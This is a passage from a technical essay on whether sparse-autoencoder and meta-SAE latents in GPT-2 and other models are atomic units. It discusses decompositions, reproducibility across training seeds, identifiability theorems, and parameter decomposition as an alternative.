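Results from similar SAEs suggest that the real directions would beat this null. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads across. For latents that recurred in nearly every training run, effective rank was about 80% of the maximum, or roughly 620 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the four best random meta-latents would cover about 6% of a direction. This estimate is rough because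 effective rank can stay high even when a few dimensions account for much of the variance.

The meta-latents' labels need a control too. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of those latents could still score highly. Training a meta-SAE on one of these SAEs would show how often meta-latents get plausible labels when the underlying model has learned no concepts.

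### Monday is not made of Sunday and Tuesday

Beating the null would show that latents share structure, but concepts can share directions without being made of one another. Days of the week are an example. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2's SAE reconstructions of weekday names formed a cycle. Suppose the seven days have directions of length one, evenly spaced around a circle, so that neighbours are about 51.4 degrees apart. Then

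$$d_{Monday} = 0.80\,d_{Sunday} + 0.80\,d_{Tuesday}$$

This decomposition is exact, sparse and easy to interpret, so it meets the argument's conditions better than any real example. But the sum only reflects where Monday lies on the circle. Monday isn't made of Sunday and Tuesday, because the same equation holds for every day of the week, and Monday would then also be a part of Sunday and Tuesday.

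The Einstein decomposition is harder to explain in this way. Its components connect Einstein to largely unrelated groups, such as scientists, Germans and words that start with a capital E. A latent that shares a different direction with each of several such groups looks more like a combination of those directions than a point between two neighbours.

### Are the components simpler?

A decomposition also doesn't have to run from complex to simple. Take the three compound directions for blue square, blue circle and blue triangle. Their sum contains "blue" three times and each shape once, so its squared cosine similarity with "blue" is

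$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 0.75$$

Three compounds therefore cover 75% of the simple direction's squared length, above the 55% average for the GPT-2 meta-SAE. Someone who started with the compound dictionary could describe "blue" as a sum of blue square, blue circle and blue triangle, and every label would make sense.

The reason to treat "blue" as the simpler unit is that six simple directions can rebuild all nine compounds exactly, and the gap between the two numbers widens with more colours and shapes. The argument for treating the parts as basic therefore depends on how often the dictionary reuses them, and we can learn little about that from one latent's decomposition.

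Meta-latents could also be compounds, since a meta-SAE trains under the same kind of sparsity limit as its base SAE. The original post acknowledges this and warns that meta-SAEs may learn common compositions of compositions. Its authors think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than base latents, but they would not be surprised if meta-latents were only about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also do not expect a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the previous one, to keep finding more atomic units.

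This is a problem for anyone who wants to use meta-latents as the basic units, but less so for the claim that base latents are not basic. If "large blue square" splits into "large blue" and "square", it is a compound even though "large blue" is also one. The argument fails only if the components are no simpler than the latent, as with Sunday and Tuesday. The post concedes that it can be unclear which concept is more basic. Einstein, for example, is arguably more fine-grained than "man" and may be the better unit in some contexts.

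### What the directions leave out

A model can use a combination as a single unit even if its direction is an exact sum of other directions. A meta-SAE can't detect this because it has no information about when latents fire or what the model does with them.

Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the strengths of "blue" and "square" and subtracts 1.5. If both are present with a strength of 1, the result is 0.5 and the neuron fires. For a blue circle or a red square, the result is −0.5 and it stays off. This computation is specific to blue squares, so a single "blue square" latent would be the natural unit for describing the neuron. Separate latents would be better for a neuron that reads only colour.

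One reply is that decoder directions do bear on computation. A latent adds its direction to the reconstruction, so any neuron that reads the "German" direction will also respond to an Einstein latent that contains it. But this makes the component relevant only if GPT-2 has such neurons. Finding out requires an intervention, and the Tokyo edits are too small an experiment to settle whether it does.

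### Does Einstein contain "German" or imply it?

The original post uses two accounts of complex concepts from the philosophers Laurence and Margolis (1999) to discuss what counts as a part.

On the containment account, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. "German" and "scientist" would be parts of the Einstein concept, and the meta-SAE's output would be an incomplete list of those parts. Without "German", the Einstein concept would be incomplete. Containment also puts concepts in order, because a whole can't be part of its own parts. It therefore makes sense to call some latents more atomic than others and to ask whether there is a lowest level.

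On the inferential account, a concept is complex because of its relations to other concepts, usually a tendency to infer them. Einstein could then be a single unit that leads the model to "German" and "scientist", and the decomposition would list these inferred concepts rather than Einstein's components. Such relations can also be circular, since "famous physicist" may lead to Einstein as easily as Einstein leads to "physicist". The post suggests that latents would be nodes in a cyclic graph, with no strict hierarchy from complex to simple.

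The component for words that start with a capital E fits the inferential account better. The letter is hardly part of the concept of the man, but connecting him with the spelling of his name is useful for predicting text. A defender of containment could answer that the latent represents the name as well as the person.

A sum of directions is compatible with both accounts. In the earlier example, the activation vector is $e + g + p$, where $e$ is the part specific to Einstein. On the containment account, the whole sum represents Einstein. On the inferential account, only $e$ represents Einstein, while $g$ ("German") and $p$ ("physicist") are conclusions that earlier layers have added. An SAE trained on these activations would learn the same decoder direction in both cases.

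The post's explanation of compounds, that Einstein always entails being German and a physicist, can also be read as either inference or containment. It sounds like inference, but the authors say they sympathise with containment when they describe some latents as more atomic. They call these early thoughts and don't commit to either account.

### Do different training runs find the same latents?

If latents were the model's basic units, one would expect repeated training runs to find the same ones. But two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 53% of their latents in EleutherAI's blog post and 42% in the later paper by Paulo and Belrose. Both figures appear to come from the same setup on Pythia-160M, and neither source explains why they differ. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the paper reports that only 30% of latents were shared.

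More runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In one pair of runs, an unmatched latent was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who trained a single SAE with another seed could have missed this latent. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicted the latent's activity.

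These figures seem to conflict with the 94% overlap between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. The looser matching rule used for the 94% figure explains little of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that dropping one-to-one matching barely changed their result. The difference in SAE type matters more, as the GPT-2 SAEs used an L1 penalty and the main EleutherAI results are for TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared both types on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each SAE. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. JumpReLU, also in the table, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

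| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance of activations explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 SAEs are much more reproducible, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. Longer training makes TopK SAEs more reproducible, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

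The base SAE that Leask and colleagues decompose is also an L1 SAE, from the same series that gave the 94% overlap. A dictionary can therefore be fairly reproducible and still decompose. In the coloured shapes example, the nine compounds give a lower loss under an L1 penalty than the six simple directions, so every run that trained well would find the same compounds. Agreement between runs is evidence that the dictionary is unique, but not that its latents are atomic.

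Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are not simply noise either. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 100 true features, of which 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently.

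Asking which latent in such a plane is atomic may be the wrong question, because the reproducible unit is the plane, and any set of directions within it is partly arbitrary. A meta-SAE could still break those directions into sums, as with the weekdays, without finding anything more basic. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The unstable latents they found also matter less individually than stable ones. They fire less often, mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and have little effect on the model's predictions when removed.

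Lewis Smith's essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) is often cited for doubts about a single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose cite it when they point out that hoping to list all of a model's features assumes a unique and objective decomposition. Leask and colleagues cite it for the possibility that a large SAE learns features for nine coloured shapes instead of six simple features. The original meta-SAE post endorses Smith's view that the field would progress faster if researchers examined such assumptions more carefully.

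### When must training runs agree?

Identifiability theory is about when the data determine a single answer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs with unlimited data must give almost the same dictionary and activation values, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee this, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

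They also prove near-identifiability if reconstruction is accurate, the latents active on any two inputs have sufficiently distinct directions, the strengths of active latents vary, and latents occur in varied combinations. In particular, for every latent, some pairs of inputs must share only that latent.

The Einstein example breaks this last condition. If a dictionary had separate latents for $e$, $g$ and $p$, any two mentions of Einstein would activate all three, so no pair of inputs would share only $e$. The coloured shapes break a different condition, because their colours and shapes always have the same strength. The theorem doesn't rule out successful training in these cases, but it doesn't guarantee it either, and these are the cases where sparsity favours compounds.

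Other recovery results have similar gaps. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs can fully recover the true features when these are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. That condition fails for a coloured shape, which always has two features, and for Einstein, who is both "German" and "physicist". *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits the number of features per input and assumes that their directions are nearly perpendicular. Its theorem identifies the minimal set of features. Minimality is a useful criterion here because it would select six simple directions over nine compounds if the theorem's assumptions held.

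Consistency between runs is harder to achieve on language models than on synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and matched their latents one to one. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 40%. Allowing negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on one synthetic dataset. On Pythia, it had the best reconstruction of any design but lowered the overlap to 38%. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs activate matching latents on the same input.

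### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using the one that works best for the task. In their tests, no size was always best. They used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, with tasks such as detecting the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy was irregular and differed between datasets. In another test, they removed the latents for one category and checked whether only the classifier for that category got worse. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not at every increase in size.

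The original post compares latents and their parts to organisms and cells, which are both useful levels of description in the natural sciences. On this view, a latent can be worth using even if it has parts. Someone who wants to detect mentions of Einstein has no reason to replace one accurate latent with six less specific ones.

This approach works best when success is measurable. It is less helpful for safety claims that depend on a complete list of features, such as a claim that a model has no feature for deception. Not finding a latent is weak evidence if another seed or dictionary size might reveal it. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide activation space, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

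Researchers who want better units can change how they train dictionaries, for example by using Matryoshka SAEs or penalizing similar directions. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method improves reproducibility, but it would keep a compound latent that appears in every run.

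### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) described an early version that requires the components to add up to the model's parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters. Their team includes Bart Bussmann and Lee Sharkey, who also worked on meta-SAEs.

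The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, from the activations and writes another, $u_c$. For every input, a separate network estimates each subcomponent's importance from 0 to 1. Training keeps the number of important subcomponents small and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination. To enforce this requirement, training searches for the combinations that change the output most.

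The requirement disfavours compounds because a subcomponent has no threshold. An SAE encoder can keep a "blue circle" latent inactive on a blue square by subtracting an offset. A subcomponent that reads "blue circle" can't do this, so it responds to the blue in a blue square at half its usual strength. Switching it on or off would then change the output, so it must count as important. The same applies to the other three compounds that share a colour or shape with the input. Describing a blue square would therefore take five important subcomponents from the compound set, compared with two from the simple set.

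The results fit this reasoning. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, it used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. Transcoders, SAE-like networks that imitate a layer's computation, used almost all their latents regardless of how many they had. Parameter decomposition may therefore avoid the dependence on dictionary size that led Leask and colleagues to doubt canonical units. But a stable count doesn't show that each subcomponent is atomic, and some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input.

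The decomposition is also far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition held up against a short search for damaging combinations, but a 160-step search found combinations that made the model's predictions almost unrecognisable. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they describe the result as "clearly not at all robust" to searches of that length.

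A subcomponent of the weights that reads $e$ and writes $g$ would be direct evidence that the model infers "German" from Einstein. Decoder directions can't provide this evidence. Whether such a subcomponent exists is still unknown, because Bushnaq and colleagues studied other behaviours, including how their model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets.
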